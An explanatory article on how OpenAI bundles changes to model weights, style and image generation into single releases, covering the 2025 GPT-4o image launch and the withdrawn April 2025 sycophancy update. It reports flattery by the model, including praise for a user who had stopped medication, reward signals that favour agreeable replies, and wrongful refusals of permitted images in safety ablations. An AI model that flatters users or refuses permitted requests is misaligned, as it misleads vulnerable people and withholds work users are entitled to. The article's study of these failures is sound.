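# Model updates that combine new abilities, a new conversational style and image generation

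## What a model update contains and why its parts ship together

Companies that run AI chat services regularly replace or adjust the model behind them, and one release often changes the model's knowledge, its conversational style and the features around it. A bundled update is a release that changes at least two of three things: a product's abilities, its style and its features. OpenAI issued a typical one on 29 January 2025 for GPT-4o, a model it had launched in its chat service, ChatGPT, the previous May. The update has a single entry in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*.

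The entry lists four changes. GPT-4o's training data now ran to June 2024 instead of November 2023. The model was better at reading uploaded images such as charts and diagrams, and it scored higher on two benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) that combine pictures with text. It did better in maths, science and coding. It also used more emojis, particularly with people who used them first. A student who found GPT-4o's physics explanations clearer that February could not tell whether the newer data, the better science skills or the chattier style was responsible.

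### The layers of a chat product

Everything else in a model update depends on the model's weights, the numbers that training sets and that determine the model's output. One fixed version of the weights is called a snapshot. Training on a large amount of text first produces a base model. Post-training then uses example replies and rewards to shape how the model answers.

OpenAI described its post-training in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Its engineers first train the base model to imitate ideal replies written by people or existing models. They then have the model reply to prompts and score each reply. Training on these scores, called reward signals, makes similar replies more or less likely. OpenAI uses many signals, covering whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether users like it, and whether it fits the Model Spec, the company's public document on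 how its models should behave. Giving one signal more weight can change the model's manner even if nobody has written a new example reply.

The system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the company places before every conversation and can change without retraining the weights. On 22 January 2026 OpenAI changed the system prompt of GPT-5.2 Instant, then a ChatGPT model for quick replies, to make it more conversational. On 10 February it made the same model's tone more measured in both ChatGPT and the API, the service through which outside developers use OpenAI's models. Developers write their own instructions in the API, so the February change was probably made in the weights. ChatGPT users would have noticed both changes in tone, but could not have seen that one came from the system prompt and the other probably from the weights.

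The outermost layer is the tools and interface, including web search, memory of past chats, image generation, buttons and settings. A setting can alter answers without changing the weights. In January 2026, for example, OpenAI shortened the time that GPT-5.2 Thinking, the slower reasoning version, spent on a question at two of its levels. It also shortened a third level by mistake, and restored it on 4 February.

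The layers also depend on each other. In May 2025 OpenAI had to reword GPT-4o's system instructions so that the model would call the image tool when a user wanted a picture. To users, the fault would have looked like a missing ability. The emojis of January 2025 could have come from post-training or a line in the system prompt, and OpenAI did not say which.

### Three kinds of bundling

Some bundled updates hold together much more tightly than others, and this decides whether a company can undo one part and keep the rest.

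Changes trained into the same weights are the most tightly bundled. Examples include the better science and newer knowledge in the January 2025 update, and GPT-5.3-Codex, a February 2026 coding model for which OpenAI merged the training methods of two model lines. Such changes do not stay separate inside the model. *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains how several OpenAI models came to mention goblins and gremlins far too often. OpenAI had trained its models to adopt a "Nerdy" personality if the user selected it, and one reward signal in that training happened to favour metaphors with creatures. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. During training, however, the habit grew by nearly the same proportion in replies written without the Nerdy instructions as in replies written with them. This is fairly direct evidence that the habit spread,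 although it comes from OpenAI's own inquiry and outsiders have no access to the training runs.

A company cannot remove a single change from a model's finished weights. It can roll back the whole update by restoring the earlier version, but this also removes the changes it wanted to keep. In April 2025, OpenAI rolled back a GPT-4o update that had increased sycophancy, a model's tendency to please or agree with the user at the expense of truth or the user's interest. It did the same in June 2025 with a snapshot of o4-mini, a small reasoning model. The snapshot was meant to improve the length of responses, but within a week automated monitoring detected a rise in content flags.

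The alternative is to retrain the model or suppress the fault with an instruction. When GPT-5.5 turned out to have the same habit of mentioning goblins, OpenAI added a line against it to the instructions in Codex, its coding tool. OpenAI also published a command that removes the line for users who want the goblins back, so the habit was evidently still in the weights.

A looser bundle consists of separate parts that the company switches on together. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, the company introduced the GPT-6 model in ChatGPT's ordinary chat on 7 October 2026, along with Intelligent UI, a feature that mixes text with diagrams, calculators and other interactive elements. The two are at least partly separable, since the most expensive reasoning option kept using another model, GPT-6 Astra, without Intelligent UI. OpenAI could presumably turn the feature off and leave GPT-6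 answering in plain text, but some of the skill of picking a suitable format is probably in the weights and would stay there unused.

In the loosest kind of bundle, the parts share only an announcement. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) covers more than 20 announcements from the company's developer conference on 29 September 2026. The release notes for that date include a new coding and office model called GPT-6.1 Sol, shareable user profiles, a $500 monthly plan and a change to the usage allowances of an existing plan. These reached different customers at different times, and none depends on the others. A month later OpenAI cancelled the cut in allowances it had announced that day, without having to change any model.

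Many real releases mix these kinds. MacRumors' *ChatGPT Is Smarter, More Accurate, and Less Obsessed With Emojis After Upgrade* (2026) describes GPT-5.5 Instant, which became ChatGPT's default model on 5 May 2026. The update closely resembles the January 2025 one, with better image analysis and better answers in science and maths, but this time emoji use fell. It also added memory sources, a display of the past chats and files used for an answer. OpenAI gave that display to every ChatGPT model, including old ones, so it could remove the display without changing GPT-5.5 Instant, but it could not separate the improvement in science from the tidier style in this way.

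### Why companies bundle

Much of the bundling follows from how companies train models. A post-training run serves many aims at once, and every reward signal in it acts on the same weights. OpenAI says it often tests many minor adjustments independently, then combines them into one updated model, which it evaluates for launch. It had released five major updates to GPT-4o this way in about a year. Under this procedure, the public gets only the combined model, never a version with just the better science skills or just the new tone.

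Evaluation is another reason to ship the parts together. Each candidate for release goes through automated tests of ability and style, hands-on sessions with experienced staff, safety tests, and finally an A/B test, in which randomly chosen users get the new version and the company compares their reactions with those of users on the old one.

Two candidate models need roughly twice as much safety testing as one, so combining changes in a single model saves work. In August 2026, OpenAI replaced GPT-5.5 Instant with chat versions of two newer models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026), the system card (a published safety report) for that release, includes test results on forbidden content, teenage users, images, long simulated conversations about mental health, attempts to trick the model into causing harm, medical questions and factual errors. Its section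 on biological weapons includes several more tests, one of which has 350 questions about virology. OpenAI does not say that it combines changes to save work; that is an inference from the number of tests.

The same system card reports a regression, meaning that a new version does worse in some respect than the one it replaces. GPT-5.6 Sol scored significantly lower than its predecessor in the simulated conversations about self-harm. OpenAI saw no increase in bad responses when it tried the model on real users, and released it while promising to look into the discrepancy. The update also changed the accuracy, length and tone of responses, so the score alone does not show which change was responsible.

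VentureBeat explained in August 2024 that ChatGPT had until then made pictures by passing the user's request to DALL-E 3, a separate image model. A company can replace a separate model like this without changing the chat model. OpenAI had trained GPT-4o, however, on pictures as well as text, with both cut into tokens, the small units that the model processes. This allows native image generation, in which the chat model produces the image itself. That ability depends on the same weights as the conversation, so the company cannot remove it or add it separately afterwards.

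Even when a model can generate images, the company can still decide who gets to use that ability. For example, two later OpenAI products, o3 and o3-pro, used the same underlying model, but only o3 offered image generation.

OpenAI has since returned to releasing image generation separately. It released ChatGPT Images 2.5 on 8 September 2026 without a new chat model (*Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5*, 2026). Images 2.6 followed in November with faster generation and animated pictures, Business Today reported in *ChatGPT Images 2.6 is here*. It has its own system card on OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page. The technical reason for bundling images with chat therefore applies only to a particular design, which a company need not choose.

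Conference dates and competition also lead companies to release changes together, though the evidence for this is thinner. It is unlikely that more than 20 projects were all ready on the morning of a conference, so OpenAI presumably held some back and hurried others. Google launched its Gemini 3 model in November 2025, and in early December OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, reportedly declared a "code red". He paused side projects and moved teams over to speed up development, according to The Standard's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.2 after code red push to counter Google's Gemini 3*. GPT-5.2 came out on 11 December, about a week after the declaration, according to MacRumors' *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.2 for ChatGPT Users a Week After Declaring 'Code Red'* (2025). OpenAI released a new image model on 16 December. The reports connect the code red with GPT-5.2, and the idea that it also brought the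 image model forward is a guess based on the dates.

### Why it is hard to say what changed

Attribution means establishing which of several changes caused a difference in behaviour. The obvious method is ablation, which means removing one change and testing again. Only the company can do this for changes in the weights, because outsiders receive only the finished snapshot.

Even the company may find that an update's effect differs from the sum of what each change does alone. This difference is called an interaction. Two changes can each be harmless alone but do damage together, as two medicines can. After the April 2025 withdrawal, OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes that "had looked beneficial individually" may have combined to produce the sycophancy. If so, testing each change by itself, as OpenAI did, would not have revealed the problem.

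Sometimes a company cannot describe how a new version of a model differs from the old one, let alone explain why. On 12 August 2024 OpenAI published a note on a new version of GPT-4o that opened with a stock phrase in quotation marks, "Bug fixes and performance improvements". OpenAI said that users tended to prefer the new version, both in experiments and in their comments. It would have liked to state exactly how the responses differed, but said that how to measure and communicate such differences was "an ongoing area of research in itself". It also said it had added good data, removed bad data and tried new research methods.

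Users noticed the change before OpenAI announced it and guessed at the cause. Some decided that GPT-4o now reasoned step by step. VentureBeat reported this as fact and then had to correct its article, because OpenAI said that the update contained no new reasoning process and that a user's own prompt could make the model describe its reasoning. Other users thought that native image generation had been switched on, but OpenAI did not comment on that guess.

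OpenAI's release notes have become more specific. The January 2025 entry names its benchmarks but gives no scores. In May 2025 OpenAI admitted that its notes had said too little about the changes it made, and it promised to describe even subtle updates and include their known limitations. By 16 March 2026, an entry in the model notes could be as narrow as a reduction in teaser phrases such as "You'll never believe…". *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI's announcement of the August 2026 update, reports that on financial, medical and legal questions, answers with at least one factual error were 68% less common with Sol than with GPT-5.5 Instant, and 62% less common with Luna. OpenAI has done less to keep its promise about limitations. The short entries on tone from February and March 2026 list only improvements, and the August update's regressions appear in the system card rather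 than the announcement.

OpenAI brought GPT-6.2 to ChatGPT on 23 November 2026 and published scores comparing it with GPT-6. Its internal score for image understanding rose from 47.4% to 71.7%, as Mynavi News reported in *ChatGPTに「GPT-6.2」が登場。画像理解やWeb検索、複雑な指示への追従性を強化* (2026). Its score for following complex instructions on particularly hard prompts rose from 62.5% to 78.1%, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI says GPT-6.2 is better at following complicated instructions in ChatGPT*. These are OpenAI's own tests, and they compare whole versions, so they show that GPT-6.2 follows instructions better than GPT-6 but not which change caused the improvement.

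## GPT-4o in March 2025: image generation and a new chat model in one week

OpenAI changed GPT-4o twice in one week in March 2025. On the 25th it gave ChatGPT native image generation, and on the 27th it replaced the chat model with a new snapshot. OpenAI said the snapshot wrote better code, followed instructions more closely and had a "clearer communication style". That week it also introduced new rules about what ChatGPT would draw.

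### Two releases in three days

OpenAI announced GPT-4o in May 2024 as a model that could produce both text and images, but did not release the image generation for more than ten months. The software developer Simon Willison pointed out in *Introducing 4o Image Generation* (2025) that Google's Gemini offered this ability first. According to OpenAI's *Introducing 4o Image Generation* (2025), the feature began rolling out to free users and most paying users on 25 March as ChatGPT's default image generator. Enterprise and education customers were to get it soon after, and people who preferred DALL-E could still open it separately.

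OpenAI's release note for the new snapshot covered text and code. OpenAI wrote that GPT-4o now produced simpler code for web pages, followed requested formats more accurately and handled prompts with several instructions better. It also listed "fuzzy" improvements, saying early testers found the model better at understanding what they meant. Replies were slightly more concise and had fewer nested headings and emojis, two months after an update that had added emojis. OpenAI gave no scores for these changes and said it was curious whether users would agree.

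OpenAI's model release notes have no entry for the image launch. The 27 March entry covers the coding skills, and image generation first appears on 12 May, in a one-line entry about a fix.

OpenAI also changed its content policy that week. *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities*, by the company's head of model behaviour, describes a move away from "blanket refusals in sensitive areas" towards rules aimed at real-world harm. For instance, OpenAI had tried to stop DALL-E from producing any picture of a public figure, but it now allowed pictures of adult public figures and let those who objected opt out. It became stricter about living artists, adding a refusal for requests in their style. If a user could suddenly get a cartoon of a president, the new policy was therefore probably the reason, however good the new model was at likenesses.

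### How GPT-4o made pictures

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025), the safety report released with image generation, contains the company's most direct technical description of the feature. DALL-E was a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and cleans up the whole picture over many steps. The new generator was autoregressive. Like a chat model writing text, it produced its output in sequence, with each piece depending on the ones before it.

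The model was trained jointly on pictures and text, so it learned how pictures relate to words and to one another. The generator could use the conversation and any uploaded pictures as context, so a user designing a video game character could ask for several rounds of changes and keep the character recognisable. OpenAI also said that GPT-4o could handle 10 to 20 different objects in one picture, while other systems struggled with five to eight. Because of the detail, a picture could take up to a minute to generate.

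OpenAI was less clear about the weights. It said it had built the generator into GPT-4o, "deep in the architecture", and that the generator could use everything GPT-4o knew. The generator and some version of GPT-4o must therefore have had a great deal in common. But OpenAI did not say whether the 27 March snapshot also generated images from that day on, or whether another copy of GPT-4o, with its own post-training, continued to do so. Both are possible even with a built-in generator, because a company can run two copies of one model and update only one of them.

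If one snapshot generated both text and images, the update of 27 March could have changed both, and a rollback would have undone both changes. If there were two copies, the new chat model could affect an image only through the request it passed to the copy that generated images.

Several details suggest that OpenAI used two copies of the model, one for chat and one for generating images. In the addendum, OpenAI describes a "primary chat model" that triggers image generation by calling a tool. By June 2025 two reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, could generate images too, which would be easy to arrange if all three chat models called the same generator. Developers later got the image technology under a separate name, gpt-image-1. These details aren't proof, since a model can also call itself as a tool, but a separate copy seems more likely.

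### Safety layers for pictures

OpenAI placed checks at three points between the user's request and the finished picture. The chat model could refuse to call the image tool, as its post-training had taught it to do with forbidden requests. If it called the tool, classifiers (small models that sort content into categories) examined the text and any uploaded images, and could block the request before generation. After generation, more classifiers and a reasoning model trained on OpenAI's content policies checked the picture. OpenAI had used a similar combination for GPT-4o's speech. The *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) describes how OpenAI restricted the model to pre-selected voices through post-training and added a classifier to detect any other voice.

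Users could easily attribute a refusal to the wrong part of the system. At launch OpenAI did not allow edits to uploaded photographs of children, and it used a classifier to identify them, tuned to treat doubtful cases as children. In a test on nearly 4,000 images, the classifier correctly labelled 97% of the photorealistic children but only about 78% of the photorealistic adults. A young-looking adult whose selfie ChatGPT declined to edit might have concluded that the new chat model was too restrictive, although the classifier had caused the refusal.

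OpenAI took its safety test prompts from three sources. Outside testers tried to get forbidden pictures out of the system, with tricks allowed, and OpenAI turned thousands of their conversations into an automated test. It also generated thousands more synthetic conversations to cover each part of its policy, and wrote prompts that reflected realistic situations across the safety categories. OpenAI scored whether the system avoided forbidden output and whether it avoided refusing permitted requests, and ran every test with and without the chat model's refusals.

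| Source of prompts | Layers in use | Avoided forbidden output | Avoided wrongful refusal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Outside testers | Prompt and output blocking | 95.5% | 94.1% |
| Outside testers | The same, plus chat model refusals | 97.1% | 85.6% |
| Artificial conversations | Prompt and output blocking | 96.9% | 89.9% |
| Artificial conversations | The same, plus chat model refusals | 97.5% | 83.0% |
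| Realistic situations | Prompt and output blocking | 92.9% | 99.6% |
| Realistic situations | The same, plus chat model refusals | 93.2% | 99.3% |

In this ablation, the chat model's refusals cut failures on forbidden output from 4.5% to 2.9% on the outside testers' prompts, but raised wrongful refusals from 5.9% to 14.4%. Wrongful refusals rose most for violent, abusive or hateful pictures, from 8.3% to 20.5% on the same prompts. On realistic prompts, the chat model made almost no difference to either rate.

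OpenAI chose the realistic prompts from sensitive categories, so the lower safety score on them does not mean that ChatGPT got 7% of ordinary pictures wrong. Some of the results based on few examples are also hard to interpret. The outside testers supplied only 25 examples for instructions on illegal activities, and the system scored 0.999. Marking each example once as a pass or a failure could not produce that score, so OpenAI must have repeated or weighted the examples in a way it does not describe.

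Other image models show a similar trade-off. *OVERT* (2025), a benchmark for wrongful refusals, covers five of them and reports a rank correlation of 0.898 between safety and over-refusal, where 1 would mean the two rankings matched exactly. DALL-E 3 had the best balance of the five.

The timing of the two releases mattered because the chat model's refusals came from its post-training, and OpenAI replaced that model two days after publishing the ablation figures. A new snapshot with better instruction-following might refuse fewer harmless pictures, or comply with more harmful ones. OpenAI did not say which snapshot it tested, and its note of 27 March contains no image results. If it tested the older one, the figures that included chat model refusals described a combination of chat model and image generator that ChatGPT offered for two days.

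OpenAI ran no new tests under its Preparedness Framework, which it uses to check whether a model could contribute to severe harm, for example through biological weapons. It relied on the tests it had originally run for GPT-4o, saying that the image launch did not require new ones.

### What outsiders could test separately

OpenAI offered the new chat snapshot in the API from 27 March as chatgpt-4o-latest, but image generation reached the API only in April, according to Neowin's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Images 2.0 to rival Google's Nano Banana 2*. In between, developers could test the snapshot there with text prompts, separately from the image feature. If the tidier style also appeared in the API, without ChatGPT's system prompt, it probably came from the model's weights.

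The name chatgpt-4o-latest always points to the newest snapshot, so a developer who wanted to compare the model before and after the 27 March update needed replies saved before that date. OpenAI planned to bring the improvements in the following weeks to a dated model, whose name always refers to the same version.

Suppose a biology teacher noticed on 28 March that ChatGPT's explanations of the cell had become shorter and its labelled drawings better. She could have checked the explanations in the API. The better drawings were harder to explain, because the new generator was good at lettering but the new chat model might also have sent it a fuller description. Sora, OpenAI's video service, offered the same image generator from the first day, so she could have typed her own description there, but she still would not have known whether another model reworded it before it reached the generator.

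The connection between the chat model and the image generator also caused faults. One was ChatGPT's failure to call the image tool, which OpenAI addressed in the system instructions on 12 May 2025. Neither testing the chat snapshot in the API nor testing the image generator could have revealed this fault, because it lay in how ChatGPT used the tool, and the generator runs only after it is called. Finding it required a test conversation in ChatGPT itself, with a user who wanted a picture and perhaps did not say so plainly.

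OpenAI did not disclose how often the calls had failed or when the failures began. In the almost seven weeks since the image launch, OpenAI had changed the chat model on 27 March and again on 25 April, and had withdrawn the April version four days later. The problem could have existed since the launch or begun with any of these changes. OpenAI fixed it with an instruction, but an instruction may not have caused it.

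For the addendum, OpenAI used prompts such as "a happy person" to compare the people in the new generator's pictures with those in DALL-E 3's. Some of these prompts never led to a call to DALL-E 3, so OpenAI rescaled its percentages to account for the missing pictures.

### Image models with their own version numbers

OpenAI later began numbering its image models separately from its chat models. It released GPT Image 1.5 on 16 December 2025, five days after GPT-5.2. *ChatGPT صور* (2025), the Arabic edition of OpenAI's announcement, describes the image model as working across the different chat models without any special setting.

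This let outsiders run a much better experiment than they could in March 2025. ChatGPT kept the older GPT-5.1 until March 2026, so a user with access to both chat models could request the same picture through each while the image model stayed the same. A developer could compare the image models by sending one prompt to both GPT Image 1 and GPT Image 1.5. OpenAI's announcement includes comparisons of the two image models, such as a grid of 36 specified objects drawn by each. OpenAI also reran many examples from the first launch. It estimated that the new model's poster of deep-sea creatures was about 70% accurate.

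Images 2.0 followed on 21 April 2026 and Images 2.5 on 8 September. OpenAI announced Images 2.6 on 4 November, as ETV Bharat's *Images 2.6* (2026) reported. Since Images 2.5, developers have been able to choose between a fast version called Flare and a more precise one called Sunburst. Meta also gave its image model a separate name, releasing Muse Image in the same week of July 2026 as its chat model, Muse Spark 1.1.

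Separate versions of the chat and image models make it easier to trace a change to one of them by date. GPT-6 arrived in ChatGPT on 7 October 2026, between two image releases. If a saved prompt produced noticeably different pictures on 6 and 8 October, the new chat model would be the first cause to consider. The user would need to compare several pictures from each day, because image generators rarely produce the same picture twice. Even then, OpenAI could have changed a filter or an instruction without announcing it.

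The chat model is still involved, however. In ordinary conversation, it has to recognise that the user wants a picture and turn "make it look more like the one before, but at night" into a request the image model can use. A better chat model may therefore improve the pictures even if the image model stays the same, though a chattier one may add unwanted details.

Image models now also do some of the work that chat models used to do. Images 2.0 was OpenAI's first image model with reasoning, and it could search the web and check its own output, according to Engadget's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 is better at rendering non-Latin text*. In thinking mode, the reasoning version of Images 2.0, a wrong date on a historical poster could come from the search, the reasoning or the drawing. With Images 2.6, developers can set how much the model plans a scene before drawing it, according to Mediasat's *OpenAI’s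 new Images 2.6 model can create animated GIFs* (2026). They can at least change that setting while keeping the prompt and the model fixed.

### Testing from the prompt to the finished picture

OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for Images 2.0 describes a test of most of this path. OpenAI wrote 3,112 prompts designed to produce forbidden pictures and had the model generate the images. A grading model judged each picture ten times, and OpenAI used the consensus. OpenAI then worked out whether the check on the prompt, the check on the image, or both would have caught each picture that broke its rules. It did this for both the ordinary instant mode and thinking mode.

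| | Instant mode | Thinking mode |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pictures generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Pictures that broke the rules | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
| Share of these caught by the prompt check | 77.2% | 47.8% |
| Share caught by the image check | 87.3% | 76.9% |
| Share caught by at least one check | 96.1% | 87.5% |
| Pictures missed by both | 27 | 58 |

Forbidden pictures got through in 0.8% of attempts in thinking mode and 0.9% in instant mode. The checks missed 12.5% of the forbidden pictures from thinking mode and only 3.9% of those from instant mode, but thinking mode generated far fewer of them, so testing either the checks or the generator alone would have shown a large difference between the modes. OpenAI says it trained thinking mode to turn a harmful request into a harmless picture. The forbidden pictures that remained were probably less obvious, which would explain why the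 checks caught a smaller share of them. Thinking mode produced so few at first that OpenAI ran the same prompts again to collect enough, so its larger total does not represent a wider range of requests.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) compares two generations of image model on the same set of hostile prompts. It reports that an unsafe picture reached the user for 1.64% of the prompts with Images 2.0, 1.41% with Flare and 1.09% with Sunburst. None of these differences was statistically significant. The test counts only the prompts on which two models had different outcomes, and there are few of these when the rates are so low. For extremism, the rate fell from 2.56% to zero, but the percentages in that category are consistent with a set of only 39 prompts, which would make the improvement a single picture.

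OpenAI did find a significant change in how the system reached its safe results. Both new models drew more harmless pictures in response to the hostile prompts, and the checks blocked fewer. However, OpenAI had also been improving its checks, and it does not state whether Images 2.0 ran with the old or new ones. The comparison is therefore between whole image systems, and it does not show how much of the change came from the new models.

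Neither of these two system cards gives a rate of wrongful refusals, although the 2025 addendum did. All the prompts in their main tests were attempts to get forbidden pictures, so a system that refused everything would have earned a perfect score. OpenAI may well measure wrongful refusals internally, but the published results do not show whether the later systems refuse many acceptable requests, as the chat model did in 2025.

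However, OpenAI has extended its tests of dangerous knowledge. For Images 2.0, it tried to elicit pictures, such as infographics, that could help a novice make dangerous substances, and asked a bioweapons expert to assess them. The expert found a limited number accurate enough to be potentially helpful, and OpenAI applied the safeguards it uses for models with high capability in biology. For Images 2.5, it took biology and cybersecurity questions written for language models, had the image model write its working and answer inside a picture, and graded only the answer. Neither version reached OpenAI's "High" threshold in either field, though the company kept the biological safeguards as a precaution. This method tests the knowledge an image model can reveal in a picture. For GPT-4o in 2025, OpenAI had relied on its earlier tests instead.

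OpenAI does not say which chat model, if any, passed the prompts in these tests to the image model, or whether it repeats the tests when it replaces the chat model. In 2025 it listed the chat model's refusals as the first layer of defence. In the 2026 cards the first layer is dedicated checks on the request, which should make the safety of pictures depend less on which chat model is in use. OpenAI also does not publish how often ChatGPT calls the image tool when a user wants a picture, so outsiders could not tell from either card whether the fault of May 2025 had returned.

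## GPT-4o in April 2025: the combined update that was withdrawn

OpenAI began rolling out its next GPT-4o update on 24 April 2025, four weeks after the March snapshot. It began withdrawing the update on 28 April because the model had become very sycophantic. On 2 May, OpenAI published a post explaining the episode, including the training and the decision to launch.

### From launch to rollback

OpenAI finished the rollout on Friday 25 April, and Sam Altman wrote on X that day that the company had "improved both intelligence and personality". Neowin's *OpenAI releases improved GPT-4o model with better intelligence and personality* (2025) reports that OpenAI claimed better "vibes", formatting and intuition for what users needed, but gave no benchmark scores. Aidan McLaughlin, who worked on model design at OpenAI, called the new version "super engaging".

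Complaints began almost at once. Willison (2025) cited a Reddit user's plan to sell literal "shit on a stick", which ChatGPT praised as genius. Other replies were more worrying. When one user claimed to have stopped taking medication and to be hearing radio signals through the walls, ChatGPT answered that it was proud of them for speaking their truth (Georgetown Law *Tech Brief*, 2025). Users chose these examples because they were extreme, so they don't show how often the model behaved this way, and OpenAI has not published a rate. OpenAI did accept that, beyond flattering users, the model had fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

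OpenAI's staff watched early usage and feedback for two days, and by Sunday they could see that something was wrong. Late that night they changed the system prompt, which quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday 28 April they began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable. By late Tuesday every user had the older version, according to Engadget's *OpenAI rolls back update that made ChatGPT an ass-kissing weirdo* (2025).

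The version OpenAI restored was also somewhat sycophantic. For their New York Times investigation, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. They report that OpenAI internally called the withdrawn version HH and the restored one GG. OpenAI had released GG in late March, so it was presumably the 27 March snapshot. Altman had written on Sunday that "the last couple of" updates had made GPT-4o too sycophantic (quoted in full in BGR's *ChatGPT GPT-4o Just Got An Upgrade That Everyone Immediately Hated*), and Hill and Valentino-DeVries count GG among those updates. OpenAI could have gone back further, but it kept GG because an earlier version would have lacked its gains in maths, science and coding.

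### The release note and the changes behind it

OpenAI published a short release note for the update on 25 April. A week later, its post on the failure listed rather different changes.

| | Release note, 25 April | Post, 2 May |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Memory | Better timing when saving memories | An improvement, with no details |
| Science and maths | Better problem-solving | No mention |
| Training data | No mention | Fresher data |
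| User feedback | No mention | A new reward signal from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings |
| Manner | "Subtle changes", more proactive | Noticeably more sycophantic |

Memory is the only change that is clear in both. A careful reader of the note would have known that the model's manner had changed, but not that users' ratings had contributed. OpenAI said it had not announced the update proactively because it expected it to be fairly subtle, although Altman posted about it the day it was released.

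The note contains one possible trace of the fault, a statement that the model had become more proactive and better at guiding conversations towards "productive outcomes". According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, staff who tried HH before launch found it too eager to keep the conversation going. They could have been criticising the same behaviour that the note presents as an improvement.

### How the changes may have combined

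OpenAI scores a reply by adding up weighted reward signals. According to its explanation, one of them, which it calls its primary reward signal, had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI has not said what this signal measures.

The April update added a training signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. These ratings are useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but people also like replies that agree with them. OpenAI believes that the update's combined changes weakened the influence of the primary training signal, and that user feedback probably pushed the model further toward agreeing with users.

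An example with invented numbers shows how this could happen. Suppose a user asks about a bad business plan, and the model can give either a candid or a flattering reply. The primary signal scores the candid reply 1.0 and the flattering one 0.6. OpenAI considers adding two new signals, each of which scores the candid reply 0.4 and the flattering one 0.9. The weights of all the signals in use add up to 1.

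With one new signal at a weight of 0.25, the primary signal has a weight of 0.75. The candid reply scores 0.75 × 1.0 + 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.85, and the flattering reply scores 0.75 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.675. The candid reply would score higher whichever of the two new signals OpenAI tried. With both, the new signals have a total weight of 0.5, so the candid reply scores 0.70 and the flattering one 0.75.

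Each new signal reduces the candid reply's lead by 0.225, from 0.4 to 0.175 and then to −0.05. This decline is steady, but it looks sudden to someone who checks only which reply wins. With these scores, the candid reply loses its lead once the new signals hold about 44% of the weight. OpenAI has not published its real weights, so there is no way to tell how close its training was to such a point.

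Training also does more than pick a winner, since it changes how often the model gives each kind of reply. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out the effect for an idealised form of training that rewards high scores but penalises moving too far from the starting model. Training multiplies the probability of each reply by e^(βr), where r is the reply's reward and β is how hard the training pushes, and then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. If the starting model flatters in 20% of its replies and β is 10 (both also invented), the example gives these results:

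| Signals in training | Candid reply | Flattering reply | Share of flattering replies afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Primary only | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.5% |
| Primary and one new signal | 0.85 | 0.675 | 4% |
| Primary and both new signals | 0.70 | 0.75 | 29% |

Only the last combination makes the model more flattering than it was before training. This fits Shapira and colleagues' proof that, under gentle training, sycophancy rises if replies that endorse a user's false belief earn more reward on average than replies that correct it. But adding the first new signal already makes flattery about nine times as common as it is with the primary signal alone. A person chatting with the model could easily miss four flattering replies in a hundred. A test with a thousand suitable questions would find about 40, compared with five under the primary signal alone.

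Shapira and colleagues also show that the outcome can depend on how strongly training optimizes for reward. If a few sycophantic replies earn extremely high rewards, intense training can make a model more sycophantic even when such replies score worse on average. OpenAI could therefore have made the model more sycophantic by training harder on its existing reward signals, without changing their weights. It has not said whether training for the April update was more intense than before.

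### How well the explanation fits each change

OpenAI's explanation fits user feedback better than it fits fresher data or memory. OpenAI did not explain how fresher data, which is not a reward signal, could have weakened one. It said it had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that memory increased it broadly.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, tested three possible sources of sycophancy separately. It did not test OpenAI's update, but two of the sources closely resemble changes OpenAI made. It also distinguished deserved agreement from inappropriate agreement.

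The researchers examined three existing collections of human judgments to see whether people reward agreement. The collection most like ChatGPT's ratings comes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where users compare two replies and vote for one. The preferred reply was the more agreeable one in 28.4% of cases and the less agreeable one in 19.8%, a gap of 8.6 percentage points. The gap grew to 23.4 points when the user had made an invalid claim about a moral or personal matter. For the same kind of claim in Community Alignment, which collects judgments from annotators in five countries, the preferred reply was more often the less agreeable one, by 2.3 points. User votes can therefore reward flattery, particularly when people want to hear that they behaved well, but the size and even the direction of the effect depend on who votes and what they are asked to judge.

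In another experiment, researchers trained a small Llama model with an AI judge whose grading instructions either emphasised or suppressed values such as supportiveness and social harmony. After 1,000 training steps, inappropriate agreement averaged 39.9% with the emphasised values and 36.9% with the suppressed ones, a gap of 3 points, up from 0.3 after ten steps. The effect is modest, and the researchers deliberately picked values likely to produce it, but it shows training gradually amplifying a bias in the reward.

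Personal information had the largest effect. When the researchers placed a short profile of the user directly before a question, inappropriate agreement rose in all 14 models, by an average of 7 points. It rose by 21.4 points in GPT-4o mini, a smaller relative of the model in the April update. Memory may therefore matter more than OpenAI's post suggests. However, the profiles described invented people and the researchers matched each question to its profile, whereas ChatGPT's saved memories may have little to do with what a user asks next.

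The same experiment showed an interaction in the opposite direction from the one OpenAI suspects. The profile added 3.9 points after a long conversation about science and maths that contained nothing personal, but only 1.8 after an equally long conversation involving the person in the profile. The two sources of personal information overlapped, so their combined effect was smaller than the sum of their separate effects. Only a measurement could establish whether OpenAI's changes made each other worse in April.

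### Why the checks missed it

Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI's engineers made many versions of the April update with slightly different recipes. The engineers chose a handful with the best scores for intelligence and safety and gave them to some users in A/B tests, where one version, HH, stood out.

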